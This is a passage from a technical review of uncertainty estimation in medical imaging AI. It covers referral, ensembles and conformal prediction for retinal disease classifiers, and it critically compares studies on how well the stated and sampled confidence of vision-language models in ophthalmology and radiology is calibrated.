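The labels are less certain than an exam's answer key. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019), in *DR|GRADUATE*, point out that specialists tend to disagree about the grade in complex cases. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images*, asked a junior and a senior ophthalmologist to diagnose 1,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The two disagreed on 42.5% of them. They saw only one slice of each scan,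 whereas ophthalmologists normally use the full three-dimensional scan, so doctors probably disagree less often in a clinic.

Some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. AIROGS labels these "ungradable", but a classifier whose only labels are "disease" and "healthy" has to favour one of the two.

Screening programs routinely refer patients to an ophthalmologist when a result is in doubt. Researchers can simulate this as selective prediction by sorting the test images by uncertainty, removing the most uncertain ones as "referred" and measuring the model's performance on the rest. The simulation doesn't account for the burden of referrals, although ophthalmologists are scarce in many places, and it doesn't test whether they diagnose the referred cases correctly.

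### Dropout sampling, augmentation and ensembles

The simplest uncertainty score for a classifier is one minus the probability of the most likely label. An image with a 0.95 probability of disease scores 0.05, and one with 0.55 scores 0.45. But the classifier can give a wrong label a high probability, especially on an image unlike those in its training data. Several methods therefore repeat the prediction with small changes and measure how much the result varies.

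Dropout sampling, often called Monte Carlo dropout, changes the network. Many networks use dropout during training, which means that a random share of their units is switched off at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends. For dropout sampling, the programmer leaves it on:

1. Run the same photograph through the network many times, for example 50. Each run switches off a different random set of units.
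2. Average the 50 disease probabilities and use the average as the prediction.
3. Use their standard deviation as the uncertainty score.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, give three example photographs. The first had a predicted probability of disease of 1.0 in every run, so the standard deviation was zero. For the second, the probability averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly labelled it "healthy". For the third, the probability averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it "diseased".

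Test-time augmentation changes the photograph but not the network. A program makes perhaps 20 copies, each flipped or slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured, and runs them all through the network. Again, the average is the prediction and the standard deviation is the uncertainty score. None of the changes should affect the diagnosis, so a large spread suggests that the prediction depends on something irrelevant, such as the camera angle.

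A deep ensemble uses several networks. The developer trains perhaps five, each from a different random starting point, and averages their predictions. An ensemble can also help separate doubt that lies in the image from doubt that lies in the model. The calculation uses entropy, the same measure of scatter as in semantic entropy, but applied to the two labels. For a disease probability $p$, the entropy $H(p)$ is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If $N$ members give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and their average is $\bar p$, then

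$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{average doubt of the members}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{disagreement between them}}.$$

The table compares two invented ensembles of five.

| | All five at 0.5 | Three at 0.95, two at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of disease | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.44 |
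| Total entropy | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement | 0.00 | 0.48 |

An ensemble's total entropy is almost the same when every member predicts 0.5 as when the members are individually sure but contradict each other, but the likely causes differ. In the first case, the photograph itself may be ambiguous. In the second, the training data were probably insufficient to determine how to classify such an image, and retaking the photograph may not help.

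Like sample consistency, an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share.

### Referring the uncertain cases

Leibig and colleagues tested dropout sampling on the EyePACS photographs, using 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. When they referred the 20% of photographs with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with about 87% when they removed 20% at random. These figures imply that an ophthalmologist checking the referred photographs would have found about three correct predictions for every error.

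For moderate or worse disease, AUROC rose from 0.927 with no referrals to 0.947 with 20% referred. (In this section, AUROC is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a healthy one. In earlier sections, it compared right and wrong answers.) England's National Health Service requires its screening programme to detect at least 85% of sight-threatening cases and to clear at least 80% of people without them. Leibig and colleagues met both thresholds by referring 0% to 20% of the images, depending on the network and the task. When they chose referrals using the network's ordinary probabilities, performance did not consistently improve.

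DR|GRADUATE produces its uncertainty score in a single run, along with a grade and a map that shows where the evidence for the grade lies. The network gives each patch of the photograph a number for the severity of the lesions in it, and the highest number becomes the first estimate $\hat y$ for the whole image. Another part of the network estimates a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of each grade $c$ from 0 to 4 then follows a bell curve around the estimate:

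$$p_c \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the estimate is 2.2 and the variance is 0.25, grade 2 gets a probability of 73%. With a variance of 1, grade 2 is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 40%, while grade 3 gets 29% and grade 1 gets 20%. Training penalises both wide curves and confident wrong grades, so the network learns to widen the curve on difficult images. Agreement with the specialists' grades was highest when uncertainty was low, and poor-quality photographs generally had higher uncertainty.

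The grade comes from the highest value in the map, so the map faithfully shows which patch the grade came from. It doesn't explain why the network gave that patch a high value.

Later studies tested whether uncertainty scores still work on photographs from other countries. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 benchmark in which Band and colleagues trained networks on EyePACS, a set from the United States, and tested them on both EyePACS and APTOS, a set from India. Ensembles of dropout networks did best on the American photographs, while ensembles of networks that learn a range of values for each weight did best on the Indian ones.

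Jaskari and colleagues added photographs from a Finnish hospital and Messidor-2, a French set. These are the AUROCs for their dropout network, trained on EyePACS, at different referral rates:

| Test set | None referred | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (United States) | 0.957 | 0.973 | 0.984 |
| Finnish hospital | 0.944 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Messidor-2 (France) | 0.969 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
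| APTOS (India) | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.862 |

Referral made the results on APTOS worse for every method trained on EyePACS. Some images that the network got wrong with high confidence must have stayed in the set, and their share grew as the uncertain images were removed. Before any referrals, the network did almost as well on APTOS as on EyePACS, so a clinic in India could not have learned from a standard accuracy test that the uncertainty scores were unreliable there. AUROC can fall in this way even if the share of correct labels rises, but a clinic that depends on referral for safety would need to investigate the drop.

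Jaskari and colleagues also found that the usual entropy score stopped helping on the Finnish photographs when the network had to choose among all five grades. Mistaking grade 0 for grade 4 is worse than mistaking it for grade 1, so they replaced entropy with a score that accounts for how far apart the grades are, and this score did help on the Finnish photographs.

### Diseases outside the training list

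The networks described so far can only choose among the labels they were trained on, so every available label is wrong if a patient has a disease that is not on the list. Open-set methods try to detect images of unlisted diseases. UIOS, which some of the same researchers developed earlier for retinal photographs, returns an uncertainty score along with the disease probabilities and sends the image to an ophthalmologist if the score passes a threshold. FMUE, the model in the study by Peng and colleagues, does the same for OCT scans, with ten retinal diseases and "normal" as its labels.

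FMUE flagged as uncertain 9.9% of 19,046 scans from the hospital that supplied its training data. Its accuracy was 96.7% on all the scans and 98.6% on those it did not flag. The published figures imply that the flagged scans included about 63% of the model's errors, but that the model had labelled nearly four in five of the flagged scans correctly.

FMUE would have required much more manual checking on 7,416 scans from other sources and other types of scanner. Peng and colleagues report that it flagged 47.9% of these scans, and that 40.4% of the 7,416 were flagged even though the model had labelled them correctly. The results for the five separate external sets add up to about 58% flagged, so the overall figure may be too low. A clinic with one of those scanners would have had to check about half of its scans by hand, mostly to confirm labels that were already correct. This is safer than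 confident errors, but it removes much of the reason for using the model.

FMUE flagged 85% and 90% of the scans in two sets showing diseases outside its list, and 91% of low-quality scans. Its failures to flag unlisted diseases are worrying because the model then gives a confident diagnosis that cannot be right.

Peng and colleagues also found no association between the model's uncertainty and the doctors' disagreement on the 1,000 scans mentioned above (p = 0.652). FMUE was more accurate than either doctor on these single slices. Showing a doctor a slice with high model uncertainty may therefore add little unless the doctor can then take further steps, such as viewing the full scan and examining the patient.

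*Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes GlobeReady, which is closer to a vision-language model. It was trained on 475,845 pairs of eye images and text, but it diagnoses by matching a new image to stored cases rather than writing an answer. It also estimates its confidence, and its developers report that it reliably detected 62 conditions outside its list. With confidence estimates, its accuracy reached 99.4% on photographs and 96.2% on OCT scans. Such figures mean little for any system that sets uncertain images aside unless the share set aside is also given, as FMUE's results on other scanners show.

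### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another name for conformal inference, the method mentioned earlier that gives a set of possible diagnoses. It needs a group of calibration cases with known diagnoses that the developer did not use for training. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, take the probability the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. If an eye has the disease and the model gave that label 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
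2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new image, keep every label whose own score would be 0.70 or less. These are the labels with a probability of at least 0.30.

An image with probabilities of 0.85 for disease and 0.15 for healthy keeps only the label "disease". One with 0.62 and 0.38 keeps both labels, so the patient goes to an ophthalmologist. The ordinary classifier would label the second image "disease" without any warning that the result was uncertain.

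The guarantee holds if the new patient is from the same population as the 99, because the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th calibration score, so the set includes the true label. The model's probabilities do not need to be calibrated. A poor model still reaches 90%, but by keeping both labels more often.

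As with any conformal method, the 90% coverage holds on average, not for each patient. In screening, the patients with lower coverage may be the few who have the disease. One remedy is to calibrate separately on diseased and healthy eyes, which requires enough diseased eyes. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases, for example because the clinic has bought another scanner.

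### A comparison across three diseases

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compares all these methods using more than 242,000 photographs from 32 public datasets. The datasets cover diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) and age-related macular degeneration (AMD, which destroys central vision). Most of the photographs were used for training. The test images in the paper's dataset list total roughly 6,000 for diabetic retinopathy, 1,400 for AMD and 850 for glaucoma, and a fifth of these were used only for calibration.

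The study used three classifiers. One builds on DINOv2, a general image model, and another on RETFound-Green, a model trained on retinal photographs. The third also builds on DINOv2 but adds a training method meant to improve calibration. In all three, the researchers froze the underlying model and trained only a final layer. They used 50 runs for dropout sampling, 20 copies for augmentation and five members for each ensemble.

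No method won throughout. Augmentation had the largest effect on expected calibration error, and its direction depended on the disease:

| Disease | DINOv2, single run | DINOv2, augmentation | RETFound-Green, single run | RETFound-Green, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.276 | 0.173 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.086 |

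Dropout sampling and ensembles changed these errors by only about 0.01. The classifier trained for better calibration used a method that had worked well on everyday photographs, but it had the worst calibration on all three diseases, with single-run errors of 0.350 for AMD, 0.165 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.277 for glaucoma.

The diseases may differ in calibration error partly because of how the researchers handled rare cases. Few of the AMD and glaucoma photographs show diseased eyes, so the researchers gave the diseased eyes extra weight in training. This helps a classifier learn what the disease looks like, but it also pushes its disease probabilities above the real frequency. Diabetic retinopathy was less rare in the data and needed less weighting, which fits its much lower calibration error. The researchers did not test this explanation.

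The results for referral varied even more. The next table shows the largest share of photographs each classifier could keep while holding the error rate on them to 5%. "Plain" means the researchers ranked the photographs by the probability of the preferred label from a single run.

| Disease | DINOv2, plain | DINOv2, augmentation | RETFound-Green, plain | RETFound-Green, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
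| AMD | 4.7% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 39.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 3.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Glaucoma | 43.7% | 60.8% | 49.7% | 58.9% |

At this error rate, DINOv2 could handle more than half of the AMD photographs with augmentation, instead of one in twenty. For diabetic retinopathy, no combination of classifier and method kept more than 6.0% of the photographs, so at least 94% would have gone to an ophthalmologist. The glaucoma figures are imprecise because the test set was small. The 58.9% for RETFound-Green, for example, has a 95% interval from about 33% to 70%.

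The AMD result also needs a check on missed disease, because the study's tables don't separate missed cases from false alarms. When few eyes are diseased, a method can make fewer errors by calling more eyes healthy. Augmentation improved RETFound-Green's calibration and referral for AMD but made the model worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.883 to 0.810.

When the researchers ranked photographs by the standard deviation of the ensemble members' predictions, the ensembles did worse than the plain probability for every disease and classifier. The invented ensembles above suggest why. If all five members predict 0.5, their standard deviation is zero, so the ranking treats the image as one of the safest even though both labels are equally likely. When the researchers ranked by total entropy instead, the ensembles did about as well as the plain probability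 for diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma.

These ensembles were also weaker than they could have been, because their members shared the same frozen model and differed only in the final layer, so they could differ little in what they detected in the photograph. Dropout was limited in the same way, whereas Leibig and colleagues applied it after every convolutional layer (the layers that extract features from the image). That may be why they found a benefit from dropout sampling and Jebeli and colleagues mostly did not. Training may matter as much as the uncertainty method, since Jaskari and colleagues got strong uncertainty scores from an ordinary network trained with extra safeguards against overfitting.

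The classifiers were also fairly weak at recognising diabetic retinopathy, with AUROCs of about 0.8, while the networks that Jaskari and colleagues trained reached about 0.95 on other test sets. The 6% limit therefore shouldn't be read as a limit on retinal screening in general. The warning against carrying a method from one disease to another is better supported, since augmentation helped the same classifier on two diseases but hurt it on the third.

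Conformal prediction was the most consistent method. With a target of 90%, its sets included the right label for between 86% and 95% of the photographs, across all diseases, classifiers and ways of making the prediction. The paper exaggerates the gain by comparing these sets with "raw" sets, which included the right label for at most 37% of the photographs and sometimes for none. A set containing only the classifier's top label would be right as often as the classifier itself, which was more than 70% of the time. Most raw sets must therefore have been empty, probably because a label needed a probability of at least 90% to be included.

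Jebeli and colleagues did not evaluate the size of the prediction sets. With two labels, a set that contains both is always correct but not useful, so the same 90% coverage could mean a clinic refers few patients or most of them. They also did not check whether coverage held within subgroups, and they say both evaluations are needed before clinical use.

### Language models that read retinal images

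A vision-language model can describe a retinal photograph, answer questions about it and suggest treatment, which no classifier can do. But general models have been poor at the basic task of recognising disease. *VOLMO* (Qin, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 20 models in which the best, GPT-4o, screened for glaucoma with 54% accuracy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

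Qin and colleagues trained a small model, VOLMO-2B, on eye images and articles from ophthalmology journals. Its average F1 score for detecting 12 eye conditions and signs was 87.4%, compared with 61.8% for MedGemma-27B, a much larger medical model from Google. (F1 combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model reports, and 100% is perfect.) VOLMO-2B's F1 for grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy was only 46.8%, which is low enough that the model should have a reliable way to express uncertainty.

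*Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FundusGround, a benchmark that tests whether a model can support its answer with evidence an ophthalmologist can check. It has 72,706 questions about 10,719 photographs, plus a separate set from two other sources. For each question, the model must give the answer, the type of lesion and its location. Locations follow a standard grid that divides the central retina into nine regions: the centre, and an inner and an outer ring of four quadrants each. One example asks whether a photograph shows diabetic retinopathy, and the full answer is yes, with soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches) in the upper part of the outer ring.

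The table compares GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that the researchers trained to state lesions before giving its answer. GPT-4o had no special training and answered a sample of 100 questions of each type.

| Question type | Measure | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | Answers right | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| | Lesion type (F1) | 4.6% | 29.2% |
| | Lesion location (F1) | 1.3% | 21.0% |
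| Single choice | Answers right | 40.0% | 85.6% |
| | Lesion type (F1) | 5.1% | 42.0% |
| | Lesion location (F1) | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Multiple choice | Answers right | 7.0% | 69.3% |
| | Lesion type (F1) | 7.7% | 34.7% |
| | Lesion location (F1) | 3.9% | 23.4% |

GPT-4o answered two in five single-choice questions correctly but almost never located the lesions. The trained model was also far better at answering questions than at locating lesions. Strict marking explains some of that gap, because a model loses credit if it names only one of several regions that a lesion touches. Even so, an ophthalmologist who looked where the model pointed would often have found the wrong thing or nothing.

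Wang and colleagues conclude that training with lesion evidence consistently improves the answers, and the gains on their own test set were large. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, answered 57.3% of that set's multiple-choice questions correctly after training with lesion evidence, compared with 40.1% after training on answers alone. On photographs from the two other sources, the difference shrank to two points (52.2% against 50.2%), and the lesion-trained model's F1 for lesion location fell from 28.1% to 13.5%. A hospital with different cameras should therefore expect much less benefit.

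FundusGround does not record confidence. It also averages the scores for answers and lesions separately, so they don't show how often a right answer came with the right lesion. If answers were right much more often when the model located the lesion correctly, an ophthalmologist could use the lesion to check the answer without relying on a confidence score from the model. Finding out whether the model used the lesion to reach its answer would still require experiments that alter the evidence.

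*Bridging the Gap in Ophthalmic AI* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents OphthaReason, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They used entropy to estimate how uncertain the model was about each training question. The model explored more broadly on questions it was uncertain about, while questions on which it was already confident changed it very little. The developers report that it outperformed general, medical and ophthalmic models by at least 15.47%.

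They describe this as dynamic thinking that mimics the flexibility of human experts. The mechanism sensibly directs training effort towards hard questions, but users cannot tell from it alone how sure the model is about a particular eye. Entropy is also poor at identifying questions that the model gets confidently wrong, because these look like easy ones.

The way OphthaReason's reasoning examples were made is another reason for caution. For the simpler questions, one language model described each photograph in words, and a second, DeepSeek-R1, wrote step-by-step reasoning from that description. Wu and colleagues removed examples with wrong answers, had a third model score the rest, and asked three ophthalmologists to review 50 of them. The ophthalmologists accepted 88%. These examples teach OphthaReason to write plausible reasoning about a retina, but they don't record how a person or model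 reached a diagnosis by looking at the photograph.

### From labels to free text

Some of the classifier methods are easy to apply to vision-language models when the answer is short. VOLMO's training includes questions that the model must answer with only TRUE or FALSE. A developer with access to token probabilities can use the probability of TRUE like a classifier's disease probability, including for conformal prediction. The calibration cases must then use the same question wording, since rephrasing can change the probability.

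Augmentation is the easiest method to apply to longer answers, because it needs no access to the model's internals. A user could submit rotated or slightly recoloured copies of a photograph with the same question and group the answers by meaning, as in sample consistency. Answers can also vary through random sampling, so the user would have to repeat the question with the unaltered photograph to see how much of the variation comes from the alterations. Flipping a photograph upside down moves a lesion from the upper to the lower retina, which changes the correct location in the answer. The results for diabetic retinopathy are a reason to test augmentation on each disease before relying on it.

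Users of commercial chatbots cannot use dropout sampling because it requires control of the network. They could in principle form an ensemble by giving the same photograph to several companies' models. However, these models may have been trained on much of the same public data, including the test photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

Conformal prediction is the hardest to transfer to free text, because it relies on a complete list of labels to keep or discard, and written answers have no such list. Researchers can instead sample many answers and keep those that score well enough, but if the model never produces the right diagnosis, the set will miss it whatever the cut-off. Deciding whether a set contains the right answer also takes judgement, for example when the model writes "diabetic changes" and the specialist's label is "moderate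 retinopathy". A report that names three lesions and a grade could be only partly right, so each finding would need its own confidence score.

Studies of retinal images have not yet measured models' confidence and reasoning together. Jebeli and colleagues measured calibration and referral for classifiers that give no reasons, while FundusGround tests the reasons vision-language models give but does not measure their confidence. A combined study would ask a model to give an answer, identify a lesion and state its confidence for each photograph. It would include some ungradable photographs and have several specialists grade each image. It could then show whether the model's confidence drops when the photograph is poor or the specialists disagree, and how many patients a clinic would have to refer. Researchers have already begun to measure how well vision-language models' stated confidence matches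 their accuracy on radiology images.

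## Confidence of vision-language models in radiology

Byun and colleagues gave eight open vision-language models 2,012 questions about 799 medical images. The questions come from three public collections (VQA-RAD, the English part of SLAKE, and VQA-Med-2019) and ask about the type of scan, its plane, the organ or an abnormality. The 670 closed questions have yes-or-no answers, while the 1,342 open questions require the model to answer in its own words.

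### Overconfidence at every size

For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed in meaning as the model's confidence. The figures below are therefore sample consistency, not confidence that the models stated. (The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.)

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
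|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 points |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 points |

All eight models were overconfident, more so on open questions than on closed ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 40 points on open questions and 21 on closed ones. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. In 15 comparisons between neighbouring sizes of the same model family, the larger model had lower adaptive calibration error in eight and higher error in seven.

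Sample consistency did not distinguish Qwen3-VL-32B's right answers from its wrong ones on SLAKE's 355 closed questions. Asked each question 20 times, the model gave the same answer almost every time, so its mean confidence rounded to 100%, but only 80% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

A second language model, Qwen3-4B, marked the open answers, and its errors probably made the models look somewhat less accurate than they were. A human expert checked 125 of its verdicts, most chosen because they were disputed or because all the judging models accepted the answer. The expert found that Qwen3-4B had rejected 19 acceptable answers and accepted 6 wrong ones. Errors on that scale would lower measured accuracy by a few points, far too little to explain a gap of 34 points.

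### Stated confidence and how to ask for it

The same study also prompted the models for a confidence percentage. The table compares sample consistency with this stated confidence for the three mid-sized models, with sample consistency first in each pair.

| Model and question type | Adaptive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, closed | 0.214 / 0.180 | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, open | 0.400 / 0.363 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
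| InternVL3-8B, closed | 0.152 / 0.176 | 0.66 / 0.52 |
| InternVL3-8B, open | 0.228 / 0.352 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, closed | 0.165 / 0.371 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, open | 0.256 / 0.539 | 0.71 / 0.60 |

Sample consistency was more informative than stated confidence on average, but the reverse was true for Qwen3-VL-8B on both measures and both types of question. This model gives the same answer across samples so often that even its poor stated confidence is more informative. A hospital would have to test both signals on its own model before choosing one.

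Byun and colleagues tried six ways of asking models to state their confidence and two ways of sampling answers. One prompt warned the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes, and Qwen3-VL-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on open questions rose slightly, from 0.363 to 0.381. Another prompt, which asked for three guesses with a probability for each, cut InternVL3-8B's ECE from 0.353 to 0.140 but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's to 0.420.

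InternVL3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.906 on open questions when it was asked for its answer first and its confidence in a second message. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if the model was overconfident, it got less than 10% of the questions right, compared with 54% under the ordinary prompt. The answer format or the marking probably failed, so the result is not good evidence against asking in two steps.

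The researchers conclude that no prompt helps consistently, and their results support this. However, step-by-step reasoning before each sampled answer helped more than their summary suggests. It lowered ECE on open questions for five of the six Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 models, in one case from 0.351 to 0.223. It had no consistent effect on closed questions, and the models had to generate 20 to 50 times as much text.

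### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, a common form of post-hoc calibration, corrects a model's confidence with a curve that has only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $d$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+d)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the model's original confidence and $\hat p$ is the corrected one. The developer collects cases with known answers, records the model's confidence and whether its answer was right, and picks the $a$ and $d$ that make those outcomes most probable. The fitted curve then corrects the model's confidence on new cases. For example, with $a = 4$ and $d = -3.2$, 95% becomes 65%, 80% becomes 50% and 60% becomes 31%.

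Byun and colleagues fitted the curve to one part of their questions and tested it on another. Averaged over the mid-sized models, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. Isotonic regression, which fits rising steps instead of a smooth curve, lowered the ECE slightly further, to 0.029 and 0.035. On average, no change of prompt reduced the error nearly as much as either method.

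The improvement looks smaller when measured by adaptive calibration error, which was still about 0.10 for both closed and open questions. Much of this error may be noise. If each test covered a fifth of the questions and sorted them into ten bins, each bin held about 13 closed or 27 open questions. Even perfectly calibrated scores would then have an error of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 by chance.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the confidence scores, so it could not improve how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on closed questions was 0.52 both before and after scaling, so a radiologist still couldn't use that confidence to tell which answers to check.

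### Adding a signal from altered images

To change the order, the correction needs information that the original confidence does not contain. Byun and colleagues took theirs from an existing method called VASE, which tests how a model's answers respond to small changes in the image. Their full procedure, hallucination-aware calibration, works as follows:

1. Ask the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a copy altered too slightly to affect the diagnosis.
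2. Group the answers by meaning and work out each group's share, separately for the two images.
3. Contrast the two sets of shares and compute the entropy of the result. This gives a score $h$, and a high value suggests that the answer doesn't rest on what the image shows.
4. Fit a version of Platt scaling that uses both the confidence $c$ and the score $h$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}.$$

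Suppose the fit gives $a = 4$, $b = -1.5$ and $d = -2.5$. An answer with 95% confidence and a low $h$ of 0.2 gets a corrected confidence of 73%. A second answer, also with 95% confidence but with an $h$ of 1.2, gets 38%. A third, with 80% confidence and an $h$ of 0.2, gets 60% and now ranks above the second. Ordinary Platt scaling cannot reorder answers this way.

Across the eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points on average, and calibration was about as good as with Platt scaling. On open questions, the average gain was 7.3 points overall and 10.1 points for stated confidence. Results on closed questions were inconsistent, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's AUROC for stated confidence fell from 0.558 to 0.547. The VASE score correlated only weakly with correctness on closed questions. When the researchers replaced it with the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no",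 AUROC on these questions rose by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B.

The 5.3 points overstate what the altered image adds, because the comparison is with raw stated confidence, which takes one reply, while the new method needs 20 more. A fairer comparison is with other measures that use repeated answers. On open questions, the best of these had an AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the new method reached 0.77. The gains were smaller for InternVL3-8B (0.770 to 0.789) and LLaVA-NeXT-7B (0.723 to 0.725).

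### Training a model to state its confidence

Post-hoc calibration leaves the model unchanged. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) instead retrained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state better-calibrated confidence scores. They used 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, which covers many kinds of medical images.

Each question appeared in four versions. The image was either the original or a black rectangle, and the answer options were either the original list or a shuffled one with new wrong options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. If it was right nine times with the image and three times without it, the targets were 90% and 30%.

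Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Brier}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

- The Brier part is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the target. It rewards calibration.
- The anchor part is the squared distance between the stated confidence and 50%. It stops the model from drifting to the ends of the scale without evidence.
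- The alignment part compares two versions of a question and penalises a change in confidence that doesn't match the change in accuracy. If accuracy drops by 60 points when the image goes black but confidence drops by only 10, the penalty is $(0.10 - 0.60)^2 = 0.25$.
- The KL part penalises changes in the probabilities of the answer text, measured against the original model. It keeps the model from forgetting how to answer while it learns to state its confidence.

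The researchers tested the last two parts by removing them. Without alignment, MedGemma's AUROC fell by about a fifth on OmniMedVQA. Without the KL part, its accuracy fell by 15 points on PMC-VQA, a dataset the model had not trained on.

With the full loss, MedGemma's AUROC on new OmniMedVQA questions rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but its ECE got slightly worse, from 0.146 to 0.184, possibly because of the anchor. For MedGemma, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so the pull towards 50% had four times the weight of the pull towards the target. If the loss had only those two terms, the best score would be 60% for an answer that is always right (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50%) and 40% for one that is always wrong. A model trained this way should look best calibrated where its accuracy is near 50%. Both models had their lowest ECE on PMC-VQA, where they were right 46% and 49% of the time.

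This also complicates the claim that the method cuts calibration error by 60% or more. That figure is an average over three collections, and it includes large improvements on PMC-VQA and on MedXpertQA, a very hard set where the original models were extremely overconfident. On MedXpertQA, MedGemma's ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUROC was still only 0.51, which means its confidence was lower overall but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

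### Separating capability from confidence

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, argue that training a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time lets each task interfere with the other. Their method, DualRead, never asks the model how sure it is. They first trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B on SLAKE by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then froze both models and estimated confidence from their internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text and images:

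1. The frozen model answers the question. A program runs the question, image and answer through it again and records its internal states.
2. A small classifier reads the state just before the first word of the answer and estimates whether the model can solve this question.
3. Another classifier reads the state after the last word, together with the parts of the image whose states most resemble the answer's, and estimates whether this answer is right.
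4. The program corrects each estimate with a one-number relative of Platt scaling, then averages the two on the log-odds scale. Estimates of 90% and 60% combine to 79%.

The answers stay the same, so any gain must come from the confidence. The next table compares AUROC for the two training approaches. The first figure in each pair is the AUROC of the model's stated confidence, measured on the original model for Senoglu and colleagues and on the model after it had learned to answer SLAKE questions for Xie and colleagues.

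| Method and model | Same collection as training | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Senoglu and colleagues, MedGemma-4B | 0.63 → 0.93 | PMC-VQA 0.53 → 0.64, MedXpertQA 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Senoglu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.57 → 0.88 | PMC-VQA 0.52 → 0.70, MedXpertQA 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.54 → 0.95 | average of six: 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Xie and colleagues, MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.51 → 0.95 | average of six: 0.50 → 0.65 |

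Both methods did very well on the collection used for training but lost most of the gain on other collections. A hospital's own images and questions are also a new collection, so the right-hand column better indicates what a clinic could expect.

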